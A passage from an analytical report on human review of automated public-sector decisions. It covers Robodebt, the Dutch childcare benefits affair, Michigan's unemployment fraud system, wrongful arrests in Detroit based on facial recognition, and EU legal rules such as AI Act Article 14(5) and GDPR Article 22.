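Australia used a similar shortcut on a larger scale in a scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared people's annual income in tax office records with the fortnightly earnings they had reported to the welfare agency, Centrelink. Centrelink had made such comparisons for years, but its officers used to investigate discrepancies and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the agency largely stopped doing this and told recipients to explain the difference themselves, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If they did not, it averaged the annual figure over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

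Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (The real rules are more complicated.) A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$600 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. The tax office records her annual income as A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. At that income her benefit would be only A$200, so the computer calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes A$5,200, when in fact she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year seldom do.

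When a Federal Court judge approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. These figures don't give an error rate, because some of those people had been overpaid and the true amounts are unknown.

The debts were unlawful because they were based on averaged income, while a person's entitlement depended on what she had earned in each fortnight. The government conceded this in a court case in November 2019. The lack of an official's involvement did not in itself make the debts unlawful, since Australian social security law already allowed computer programs to make decisions. In the scheme's early phase, officers had also worked through cases by hand and applied the averaging themselves.

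A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. It also found that people in government had known of the legal problem from the start, because lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the law did not permit debts based on averaging. Adding officers at the end of the process would not have changed that advice or made their superiors follow it.

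### The Netherlands: reviewers who did not know why they had the file

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority's benefits service used a risk model to score each application, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the service's use of nationality was discriminatory, and it fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

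An official who does not know that nationality raised the score cannot correct for it. But she knows that the system rated the file as risky, which may make her more likely to find fault, just as the labels beside the photographs influenced the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' study.

Even perfect reviewers could not have made the selection fair. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch applicants and 1,000 foreign ones, and 100 in each group have made a mistake. The model selects 100 Dutch files and 300 foreign ones for review, and mistakes are as common in the selected files as in the rest. Officials who never err would find 10 mistakes by Dutch applicants and 30 by foreign applicants. All 40 findings would be correct, but foreign applicants who made a mistake would be three times as likely to be caught.

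The repayments could also be out of all proportion to the mistake. For years the service reclaimed a full year's benefit when a parent could not prove that she had paid her own share of the costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and lacked a receipt for €300 might have to return all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019, so officials who applied it before then were doing what the courts allowed. The number of victims therefore does not show how often officials misread a file, since many officials will have applied the rule correctly but with the wrong result. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

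### What a second reviewer could have changed

Three things went wrong in these cases, and four-eyes review remedies only some of them. The computer-only cases in Michigan and most of Robodebt had no reviewer. The Dutch officials reviewed files without the information they needed. In all three countries, officials applied a rule that a court or regulator later rejected.

When no one reviews a case, adding a first reviewer brings most of the benefit of human checks. The post office returned several of the letters that the Michigan agency sent to one plaintiff. A single employee who read her file and was free to question whether silence proved fraud could easily have concluded that it did not, because she had never received those letters.

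When a reviewer lacks information, adding a second reviewer helps only if the second has more. Two Dutch officials with the same file and the same unexplained score would both have been unable to see the part that nationality played. The benefits service could have learned more by adding randomly chosen files to those under review. If the random files contained mistakes as often as the high-scoring ones, the model was selecting people for no good reason, and comparing the nationalities in the two groups would have exposed the bias.

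A second reviewer cannot correct a bad rule that she has to follow. Two Australian officers who averaged the woman's income would both have arrived at A$5,200. Their errors would have been perfectly correlated, in the terms used for face matches, and their agreement would have made the debt look more reliable.

Michigan's records allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The May 2017 notice *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* gives the agency's reasons for reversing 6,872 of the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement. The last column of the table is inferred from those reasons.

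| Why the agency reversed the finding | Share of reversals | Could a second reviewer have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| It had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | Not while agency policy allowed averaging |
| It reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | Only by contacting the claimant |
| It had ignored information that arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Only by waiting |
| The claimant had received no overpayment | 5% | Probably |
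| An appeals body had returned the case | 0.5% | Unclear |

A colleague who only reread the file might have prevented about 5% of these findings, or some 340. She might have prevented 20% if she had also reached every claimant the agency later reached. Nearly 5,000 of the findings came from the averaging, which ended when the US Department of Labor disallowed it. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages. Employers often didn't, so some claimants whose findings were reversed may have committed fraud that nobody could prove.

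Outside reviewers who are free to reject an agency's rule can catch errors that its own staff cannot, but this changes the agency's practice only if someone acts on their decisions. In 2017, members of Australia's welfare appeals tribunal held that averaging a person's income did not prove they owed a debt. The department did not challenge those decisions in court, but it kept averaging other people's incomes for two more years.

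### What governments required afterwards

Michigan's legislature addressed both the lack of human review and the faulty income-spreading rule. The Michigan Legislature's *HB-4982* (2016) provides that a fraud finding "shall not be based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was wilful or intentional. For benefit years that begin on or after 1 May 2017, the agency must also have weekly wage information from the employer to establish fraud from unreported earnings, so it cannot rely on income spreading. The bill passed 108–0 in the House and 37–0 in the Senate, and the governor signed it on 31 December 2016, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016).

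The Michigan rule requires one person, where Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two, but the Michigan rule is more specific about what that person must decide. It also has no exception for busy periods or for claimants who don't reply. Such a rule does not guarantee good decisions. In the year to September 2016, after the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases, administrative law judges reversed or modified its decisions in 41% of cases. That figure is not limited to fraud, and people have more reason to appeal when the agency is wrong, so it is weak evidence about the average decision.

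In August 2017 the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but the claimants had to wait longer for compensation. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), the state's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that claimants could seek money for the violation of their rights. A $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them won approval in January 2024. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw, 2023), a federal appeals court held two of the agency's supervisors immune from the suit because no earlier case had clearly established that their forms and procedures were unlawful. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices had violated the constitution.

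Australia has so far legislated mainly for disclosure. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations, published business rules and a body to monitor and audit the systems. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in November 2024. A separate privacy law passed that year will require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people. The duty starts on 10 December 2026 and does not require an official to check a debt that a program helped to calculate.

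Dutch policy concentrates on automated selection, the step that went wrong in the childcare affair. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised in October that public bodies may use computers to select people for checks without a specific law, provided that they investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. A reply to questions in the lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2025), adds that the selection may be used only to decide whether officials should act, for example by making enquiries or collecting information. Any consequences for the person must wait for meaningful human intervention. The Dutch government told the Senate that this conclusion applies not only to the tax authority but also to other agencies that carry out public services.

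The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a decision can count as automated if it depends mainly on a computed score, even when a person formally makes it. Similarly, under the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' draft guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a decision may still be solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge which information is relevant. By that standard, a Michigan employee who followed the logic trees probably would not have counted as a meaningful reviewer.

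The draft includes questions for organisations about whether their reviewers have more information than the algorithm, how they can overrule it, and whether they can correct its data. In its examples, an algorithm may treat a very high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person has a protected address. A reviewer can clear up either problem if she is free to contact the person. The draft also covers workload, authority, training and the order in which reviewers receive information.

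It is less useful against a bad rule. The draft warns that attention to the reviewer can hide a decision that is itself unethical, but it does not address whether an algorithm is appropriate for a given process. It also suggests that organisations can generally provide meaningful intervention for simple rule-based systems, because people can understand their steps. MiDAS and Robodebt were both simple rule-based systems, but the problem was that staff had to apply the rules.

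The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that public bodies, companies, foundations and academics commented on the draft guidance. The authority announced the finished guidance in July 2025 in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). It has since cited the guidance in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, which asks the tax authority for a plan. That request repeats that automated selection is acceptable only if the tax authority has dealt with the risk of discrimination in advance and regularly checks whether discrimination still occurs.

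## Human checks on face matches and passenger screening in policing

Since September 2019, Detroit's police department has required two trained examiners and a supervisor to agree on a face match before a detective can use it. That is one more person than the AI Act's two-person rule requires. In February 2023, three people approved an incorrect match, and officers arrested an eight-months-pregnant woman on suspicion of taking part in a carjacking.

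### Detroit: two wrongful arrests and one policy

The Detroit Police Department began using facial recognition in 2016 without any rules of its own. Its first full policy, *Facial Recognition* (2019), took effect on 19 September 2019. It limits searches to violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, and treats a match only as a lead that the detective must investigate further. An examiner who finds a lead must get at least one other examiner and a supervisor to agree, and all of them must sign.

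This policy took effect in September 2019, during Robert Williams's case. Someone had stolen five watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018. According to the department's own *Facial Recognition Technology Policy Review* (2024), a detective requested a face search on 8 March 2019, and the department forwarded the request to the Michigan State Police because it had no trained examiner on duty. Three days later, after a peer-reviewed examination, the state police named Williams. Prosecutors authorised a warrant in August, and officers arrested him at his home in January 2020. He spent thirty hours in detention, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him.

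The policy therefore took effect after the search and the warrant. It was in force when officers made the arrest, but it did not require them to re-examine older warrants that relied on a match. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department later said that its staff had only general policies to guide them at the time of the arrest, although the directive on facial recognition was almost four months old by then.

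The department's review concludes that the later policy would have prevented the incident. That is probably right, because shoplifting is not a violent crime and the unit would have had to refuse the search. The second examiner would not have been the reason, as the match had already passed a peer review at the state police.

Porcha Woodruff's case is a better test, because the policy covered it from start to finish. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a man reported that a woman he had spent the day with had helped someone rob him of his car at gunpoint. The detective, LaShauntia Oliver, obtained petrol station footage of a woman returning the victim's stolen phone and requested a search. The software produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, a crime analyst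 reviewed his choice, and the unit's executive manager confirmed it.

The security camera still was poor, and the woman's hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The court record contains no explanation of how the investigator narrowed 73 faces to one. The city's expert described his training but not his method.

The department told Michigan Public that its procedure involved "three independent sign offs". But in the steps described by the Detroit Police Department (2024), the second analyst becomes involved only after the first has found a possible candidate, and the supervisor only after the second has agreed. Each can therefore know the earlier answer, and the policy does not require anyone to hide it. Knowing an earlier answer was enough to sway the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment.

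Four more people then missed the error. The victim picked Woodruff's photograph from a line-up, a police captain approved the request for an arrest warrant, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it. The last three presumably judged a written request, so they had little chance of noticing that two faces differed.

Oliver recognised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, because the woman in the footage was not heavily pregnant. By then she could not easily correct it. She testified that the decision to hold Woodruff was above her authority because there was a valid warrant. She could not reach the prosecutor's office, and the magistrate at the hearing told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff left the detention centre that evening on a personal bond of $100,000 and went to hospital with contractions. The charges stood until 7 March,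 almost three weeks after the arrest.

The check that finally worked was having someone who had watched the footage look at the suspect, which required no skill in comparing faces. Woodruff's lawyer argued that Oliver could have done this earlier by driving fifteen minutes to her house. Police also had a lead that did not come from the software. On the day of the search, they arrested a man driving the stolen car, who told them that the woman was called Trinidad and that he was friends with her on Facebook.

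### Why the line-up was not independent evidence

The detectives in both cases thought they had confirmed the match because a witness had picked the same person from a photo line-up. In a photo line-up, an officer shows a witness a photograph of the suspect among several "fillers", photographs of people the police know to be innocent. Picking the suspect normally counts as evidence, because a witness would pick someone who does not resemble the culprit only by luck.

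A face search removes that protection. The state's mug shot database contained more than five million photographs some years before Woodruff's arrest, so a wrong match is probably a close lookalike. An officer then chooses five fillers by hand from a much smaller stock, so they will usually resemble the culprit less. A witness who looks for the most familiar face will tend to pick the lookalike because of the same resemblance that produced the wrong match.

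A witness's pick from a line-up is weaker evidence of guilt when an innocent suspect would look more like the culprit than the fillers do. Suppose, for illustration, that a face match is right half the time, and that witnesses pick the suspect 60% of the time when he is guilty. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and witnesses pick him 10% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 86%. If he is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, a pick raises it only to 60%.

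The chance that the match was right before the line-up also matters. James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, once estimated that the software alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. He was talking about the technology without trained examiners, and he hadn't measured the figure. But if a match had only a 4% chance of being right, a pick from the line-up with the lookalike would raise that to about 6%.

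The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in Woodruff's case, reports that in all three wrongful arrests then known in Detroit, the witness chose the person whom the software had suggested, although the culprit was not in the line-up. The third was the 2019 arrest of Michael Oliver. James White, Detroit's police chief at the time of Woodruff's lawsuit, conceded that presenting the person who looks most like the suspect can taint a line-up.

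Williams's line-up was even weaker. The witness was a security contractor who had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the surveillance video. The contractor was therefore matching a face to the same footage the software had searched, rather than remembering a person. The detective did not mention this in his report to the prosecutor.

Woodruff's witness had at least spent hours with the culprit, so his memory could have contradicted the software, and a refusal to pick Woodruff would have been useful evidence. But he also believed that the woman had drugged him, so he may not have remembered her well. The police used a different photograph of Woodruff from the one the search had returned, an eight-year-old mug shot. The line-up was still not independent of the search, which had picked out Woodruff because she resembled the culprit.

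Judge Judith Levy dismissed the case against Oliver in August 2025, finding that Woodruff had not shown a lack of probable cause, the level of suspicion that an arrest requires. She did not decide whether the match had tainted the line-up. She called the ACLU's arguments compelling and the arrest troubling, but she could not rule on those arguments because Woodruff had expressly declined to adopt them. The Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

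### What Detroit changed, and what it left alone

After Woodruff sued, the Detroit Police Department's first change was to require more approvals. Under an August 2023 amendment, reproduced in the department's *Facial Recognition* (2023), a detective with a face match needs written approval from two commanding officers before making an arrest or requesting a warrant.

The city settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. It paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and accepted new police rules that a federal court can enforce for four years (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024, *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice*). The police may no longer arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, based only on a face match and a line-up. Before a line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable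 evidence other than the match connects the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person.

The table applies the main rules to the two arrests, assuming that officers follow them.

| Rule | Adopted | Would it have prevented Williams's arrest? | Would it have prevented Woodruff's arrest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches only for violent crimes and serious home invasions | 2019 | Yes | No, because armed carjacking qualifies |
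| A second examiner and a supervisor must agree | 2019 | Doubtful, because the match had passed a peer review | No, because both agreed |
| Two commanding officers must approve | 2023 | Unclear | Doubtful, because a captain had approved the warrant request |
| The line-up witness must have seen the culprit in person | By 2024 | Yes | No, because he had |
| Other reliable evidence must exist before a line-up | 2024 | Yes | Yes |

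Only the last rule would clearly have prevented both arrests. It requires evidence that a resemblance cannot affect, such as phone records or DNA, so it does not depend on anyone's ability to compare faces.

The settlement also improves the information that accompanies a match. The examiner must list anything in the still that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or a covered face. Under this rule, Woodruff's report would have had to mention the hat. The examiner must also state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database and when they were taken. The report must warn that any result is false if the culprit has no photograph in the database.

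Detroit's new rules require "double-blind" line-ups, in which the officer who shows the photographs does not know which one is the suspect and so cannot give the witness a hint. The rules still do not protect the second examiner from a colleague's answer in this way. He corroborates a lead that the colleague has found, and the directive does not require him to choose from the full list first.

Since the settlement, the police have almost stopped using the software. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports that they ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules. Only one of the nine in 2025 produced a lead, compared with 60% of 115 requests in 2020. Examiners may have become more cautious, but nine searches are too few to tell.

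None of these counts shows how often a second examiner or supervisor rejected a match, so nobody outside the department can calculate how many errors the three signatures prevent. The only known failures are those that ended in a public dispute. The department says it has no statistics on how often a search led to an arrest or conviction. The settlement required the department to audit earlier arrests and warrants, dating back to 2017, that followed a face match, and to notify prosecutors where independent evidence was missing. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

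### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police also use facial recognition on crowds. A camera scans people as they walk past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the resemblance exceeds a set threshold, the system sends an alert. An officer compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. The check takes seconds, but an officer who approaches the person can talk to them and look at an identity document, which the Detroit examiners could not do.

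Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition after its cameras had probably scanned him twice. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the force had breached its legal duty to consider equality by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

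The force had answered the bias complaint by relying on its human check, which required at least two people, one of them a police officer, to decide to act on an alert before anyone approached a member of the public. The court found this insufficient. It pointed out that people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces, which is why English judges warn juries about eyewitness evidence. The check also could not replace the force's duty to investigate the software. Two reviewers who look at alerts one by one may correct some of them without noticing that most of the false ones concern Black women.

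The Metropolitan Police in London publishes figures that allow a partial assessment of the system. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts. The force classed ten alerts as false and made 962 arrests. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to establish how biased the software is, but they are a reason to test it for bias.

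Ten false alerts are also too few to show how well officers catch them. If officers had rejected five of the ten from the images alone, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of catching false alerts would run from about 24% to 76%. Only about one alert in two hundred was false, which also makes automation bias more likely. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a false alert. He said that they asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest even though he had shown them identification. He later challenged the force's policy in the High Court, with support from the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

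In December 2025, the Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software that police use to search recorded images in the national police database. At one setting, when the person was not in the database, the software wrongly returned a candidate in 5.5% of searches for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. The Home Office replied that trained staff inspect every possible match. That may reduce wrongful arrests, but the Court of Appeal had found in 2020 that this kind of answer was insufficient on its own. The government also opened a consultation in December 2025 on a new legal framework for police facial recognition.

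### Passenger records: a check that rejects most hits

The EU's system for screening air passengers provides much better evidence that human review can change outcomes. Under a 2016 directive on passenger name records, airlines send booking data, including names, itineraries, payment details and contact information, to a special unit in each member state. Software compares the data with police databases and preset profiles. A profile might select people who pay cash for a last-minute ticket on a route that smugglers use.

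Article 6(5) of the directive requires the unit to review every hit individually "by non-automated means" before passing it to the police or another authority. One reviewer is enough. The directive also prohibits decisions that seriously affect someone if they are based solely on the automated processing.

According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, the software flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11% of passengers after human review. Reviewers therefore dropped about 81% of the hits. The Court of Justice, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), put the proportion slightly higher, at no fewer than five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019.

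This check has the largest measured effect of any described so far. The task is probably easier than comparing faces, for two reasons. Booking data often lack a date of birth, so many hits are likely to concern people who only share a name with a suspect, and a reviewer can settle the matter by looking up the date of birth, which the software did not have. She also expects errors because she sees them all day, whereas the officer beside a London camera rarely sees one.

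The Court of Justice was considering a challenge by a Belgian human rights organisation. It upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly, partly because so many hits were wrong, and it was unusually specific about the human review:

- Units must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a hit concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing has discriminated.
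- They must apply these criteria consistently, so that the outcome doesn't depend on who is on duty.
- They must keep records of each review, so that the unit and its supervisors can check whether it was lawful.
- The authorities that receive a hit must, where relevant, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the profiles without human intervention. It reasoned that a reviewer cannot properly examine a hit if nobody can tell why the program flagged the passenger. Dutch benefit officials had the same problem with unexplained risk scores.

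These requirements are more demanding than Article 14(5) of the AI Act in one respect, because they cover what reviewers look for as well as how many people look. Requiring consistency carries a risk, though, because reviewers will all repeat any mistake in the written criteria, as Michigan's fraud investigators did with the agency's logic trees.

The figures leave the most important question open, because they record only what the reviewers decided. Nobody reports how many of the 1,100 hits passed on per million passengers were wrong. Two very different offices could produce the same totals:

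| Per million passengers (invented breakdown) | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Hits that deserved action | 1,000 | 400 |
| Of these, passed on | 950 | 300 |
| Hits that did not deserve action | 4,900 | 5,500 |
| Of these, passed on | 150 | 800 |
| Total passed on | 1,100 | 1,100 |

The careful office passes 3% of the mistaken hits to the police, and the careless office passes almost 15%. Most of the people the careless office refers to the police were flagged by mistake. The careless office also rejects a quarter of the hits that deserved action, compared with 5% in the careful one. A high rejection rate can therefore mean that the reviewers are good, that the software is bad, or both.

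The records that the Court of Justice requires would allow a unit to check its reviewers' decisions. The unit could give a random sample of past hits, both accepted and rejected, to a second reviewer who does not know the first decision. It could also ask the police what happened to the people whose names it passed on. Disagreements between reviewers would show how consistent the unit's decisions are, but only the follow-up with the police could reveal mistakes that both reviewers make.

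## Whether courts, legislators and regulators narrow open-ended exemptions

The EU's Court of Justice read detailed requirements for criteria and records into a briefly worded duty to review automated matches on passengers. The US Tax Court, by contrast, has read the exemption for computer-generated penalties broadly. In *Walquist* it applied the exemption to a penalty that depends only on the size of the shortfall, and later, in *Piper Trucking*, to one for intentionally disregarding a filing duty. Article 14(5) of the AI Act could develop in either direction. Much depends on who decides that an exemption applies, whether they must give reasons, and what replaces the human check.

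### Who may lift the two-person rule, and by what kind of law

Police and immigration authorities have no experience of the disproportionality exemption yet, because the two-person rule does not apply until 2 December 2027. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, AI components of the EU's large databases, such as Eurodac, have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were on the market before August 2027. Other older systems can also wait if their design does not change significantly. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that test applies to the type and model, so a police force that buys another copy of an unchanged older model in 2028 might also have until 2030.

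A legislature can pass an exempting law before the rule takes effect. If a parliament does so in 2027, its police will never have to verify a match twice.

Such laws may be hard to find. Germany now has a law to enforce the AI Act, and it makes the Federal Network Agency the central supervisory and complaints authority, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). But Article 14(5) allows a country to put the exemption in a different law, such as a police, immigration or asylum act, and does not require anyone to report it. By contrast, Article 5(5) requires a country that allows live facial recognition in public places to lay down detailed rules and notify the Commission of them within 30 days of adopting them.

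The law in question may not have to be a statute. Under Recital 41 of the GDPR, a legislative measure does not have to be an act of parliament unless the country's constitution requires one, but it must be clear, precise and foreseeable for the people it affects. The same approach to the AI Act seems likely. A published ministerial decree might then qualify, but an internal police circular should not, because nobody outside the force could know about it.

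Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights limits what a law that creates an exemption can do. Any limitation on a Charter right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights, and go no further than necessary. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, but the Court of Justice reads that condition broadly. In *N.S.* (2011), a case about transfers of asylum seekers, it held that a state implements EU law even when it uses discretion that an EU regulation gives it. A parliament that uses the option in Article 14(5) would probably also be implementing EU law, and so be bound by the Charter.

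The man in the burglary example would still have a difficult case, because the Charter contains no right to a second verifier. It protects private life and personal data, and the face search itself interferes with both. He would have to argue that the search is disproportionate without the second check. Figures on how many false matches a single officer misses would help him, but if anyone has them, it is the police. In the passenger case, by contrast, the Court of Justice was able to cite official statistics showing that most hits were wrong.

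The wording of the exemption also helps governments. The Court of Justice usually gives a term in EU law one meaning throughout the Union unless the text refers to national law, as Article 14(5) does. Judges may therefore leave parliaments more room to decide what is disproportionate. They would probably be more willing to accept a law that let a lone officer act on a live alert when someone's life is in danger than one that exempted every search by every agency without explanation. If a national court found an exempting law incompatible with the Charter, it would have to set the law aside, and the two-person rule would apply again without new legislation because an EU regulation has direct effect.

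### The duties an exempted authority keeps

Lifting the two-person rule leaves several other duties in place. The table shows how close each comes to requiring a check of every match.

| Duty | What it requires | Must someone check each match? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(3) | A judge or independent authority approves each police use of live recognition in public, and no decision with an adverse legal effect rests solely on the output | Not expressly |
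| AI Act, Article 14(1) to (4) | The provider makes effective oversight possible | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | The deployer assigns oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support | No |
| AI Act, Article 26(10) | Police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on a search of recorded images | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public authorities assess the effects on fundamental rights before deployment | No |
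| GDPR, Article 22, and Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Meaningful human involvement in significant decisions, unless an exception with safeguards applies | Usually one person |

Article 26(10) protects the man in the burglary example the most. The police might not need a judge's approval to identify him for the first time, but the ban on decisions based solely on the system's output seems to apply to every police search of recorded material. They could not lawfully arrest him on the match alone, even if his country had lifted the two-person rule.

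The ban is limited, though, because it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In Detroit, the police had both a face match and a witness's choice from a line-up, so Porcha Woodruff's arrest did not rest solely on the software, although much of the line-up's apparent weight as evidence came from the same resemblance. A European police force could avoid the ban in the same way. The ban also covers only decisions with an adverse legal effect, so it may not cover a police visit to someone's home to ask questions.

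It is also a rule for law enforcement authorities. An immigration office that acts on a face match would be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR instead, so the protection that remains after an exemption depends on which agency ran the search.

Some of the surviving duties produce information. Police must record each search under Article 26(10) in the case file and send the supervisory authorities annual reports on their use of these systems. A count of searches reveals little about errors, but the assessment under Article 27 could be more useful, because the authority has to describe how it will organise human oversight. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. Authorities will have to use the final version and notify their results to the market surveillance authority, the national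 body that enforces the Act. A legislature judging whether the second check is disproportionate needs to know how many planted false matches one verifier catches and how many more a second one catches. Supervisors would have those figures if the template required them, but not if it required only a description of staff training.

### How judges closed a gap in Article 22

The surviving protection depends heavily on the word "solely", so it matters whether an authority can avoid the protection by putting a person at the end of an automated process. The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a private German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to banks.

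A bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it described its method in general terms but would not disclose how it weighted the data, which it treated as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. If SCHUFA was right, the applicant could not get an explanation from either of them, because the bank could hardly explain a score it had only received.

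In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every instance. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. It told the German court to examine whether national law authorised the scoring. The exception for decisions authorised by national law applies only if that law provides suitable safeguards and complies with the GDPR's general principles.

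The ruling makes a nominal human step much less useful as a way around Article 22, but it does not define a meaningful one or specify how strongly a decision must draw on the software's output for the article to apply. Reviewers who reject four fifths of the passenger hits they receive clearly do not depend on the software as the bank did. Spanish police who follow a risk assessment in 95% of cases might, but a judge could not tell from the agreement rate alone. The judge would also need to know what the officers examined and what happened when the software was wrong.

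A second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), gave people a better chance of finding out how an automated decision was reached. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her unreliable. The Court of Justice held that she could ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing her how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be.

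Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected this general exemption. A company that claims secrecy must instead give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case.

This gives some hope that courts will treat Article 14(5) the same way, but the comparison has limits. The woman in Vienna relied on a right that the GDPR gives individuals, which the Austrian legislature had cut back in general terms, whereas Article 14(5) expressly allows legislatures to lift the two-person rule. She also knew that she had been refused a contract, but someone whose face the police have searched may never hear about it, and the Law Enforcement Directive lets states withhold information from that person to protect an investigation.

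### Lawmakers in Brussels and London

Legislators can widen exemptions that courts have narrowed. In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law from November 2025, the Commission proposed to recast Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also have let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even where a person could have made it. Article 22 already has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, so *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article by the German news site netzpolitik.org, simplifies a little when it describes such decisions as prohibited until now. Public authorities rely mostly on the exception for decisions authorised by law, so in practice the proposal would mainly have affected businesses.

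National governments were unenthusiastic about the changes to Article 22. The first draft of their common position, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, left them out, according to netzpolitik.org and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the deletion. In June, two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

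The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the GDPR amendments, and none are to Article 22. This suggests the governments still want to leave it alone, although the summary may have omitted a small change. The amendments could still change in negotiations, which will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

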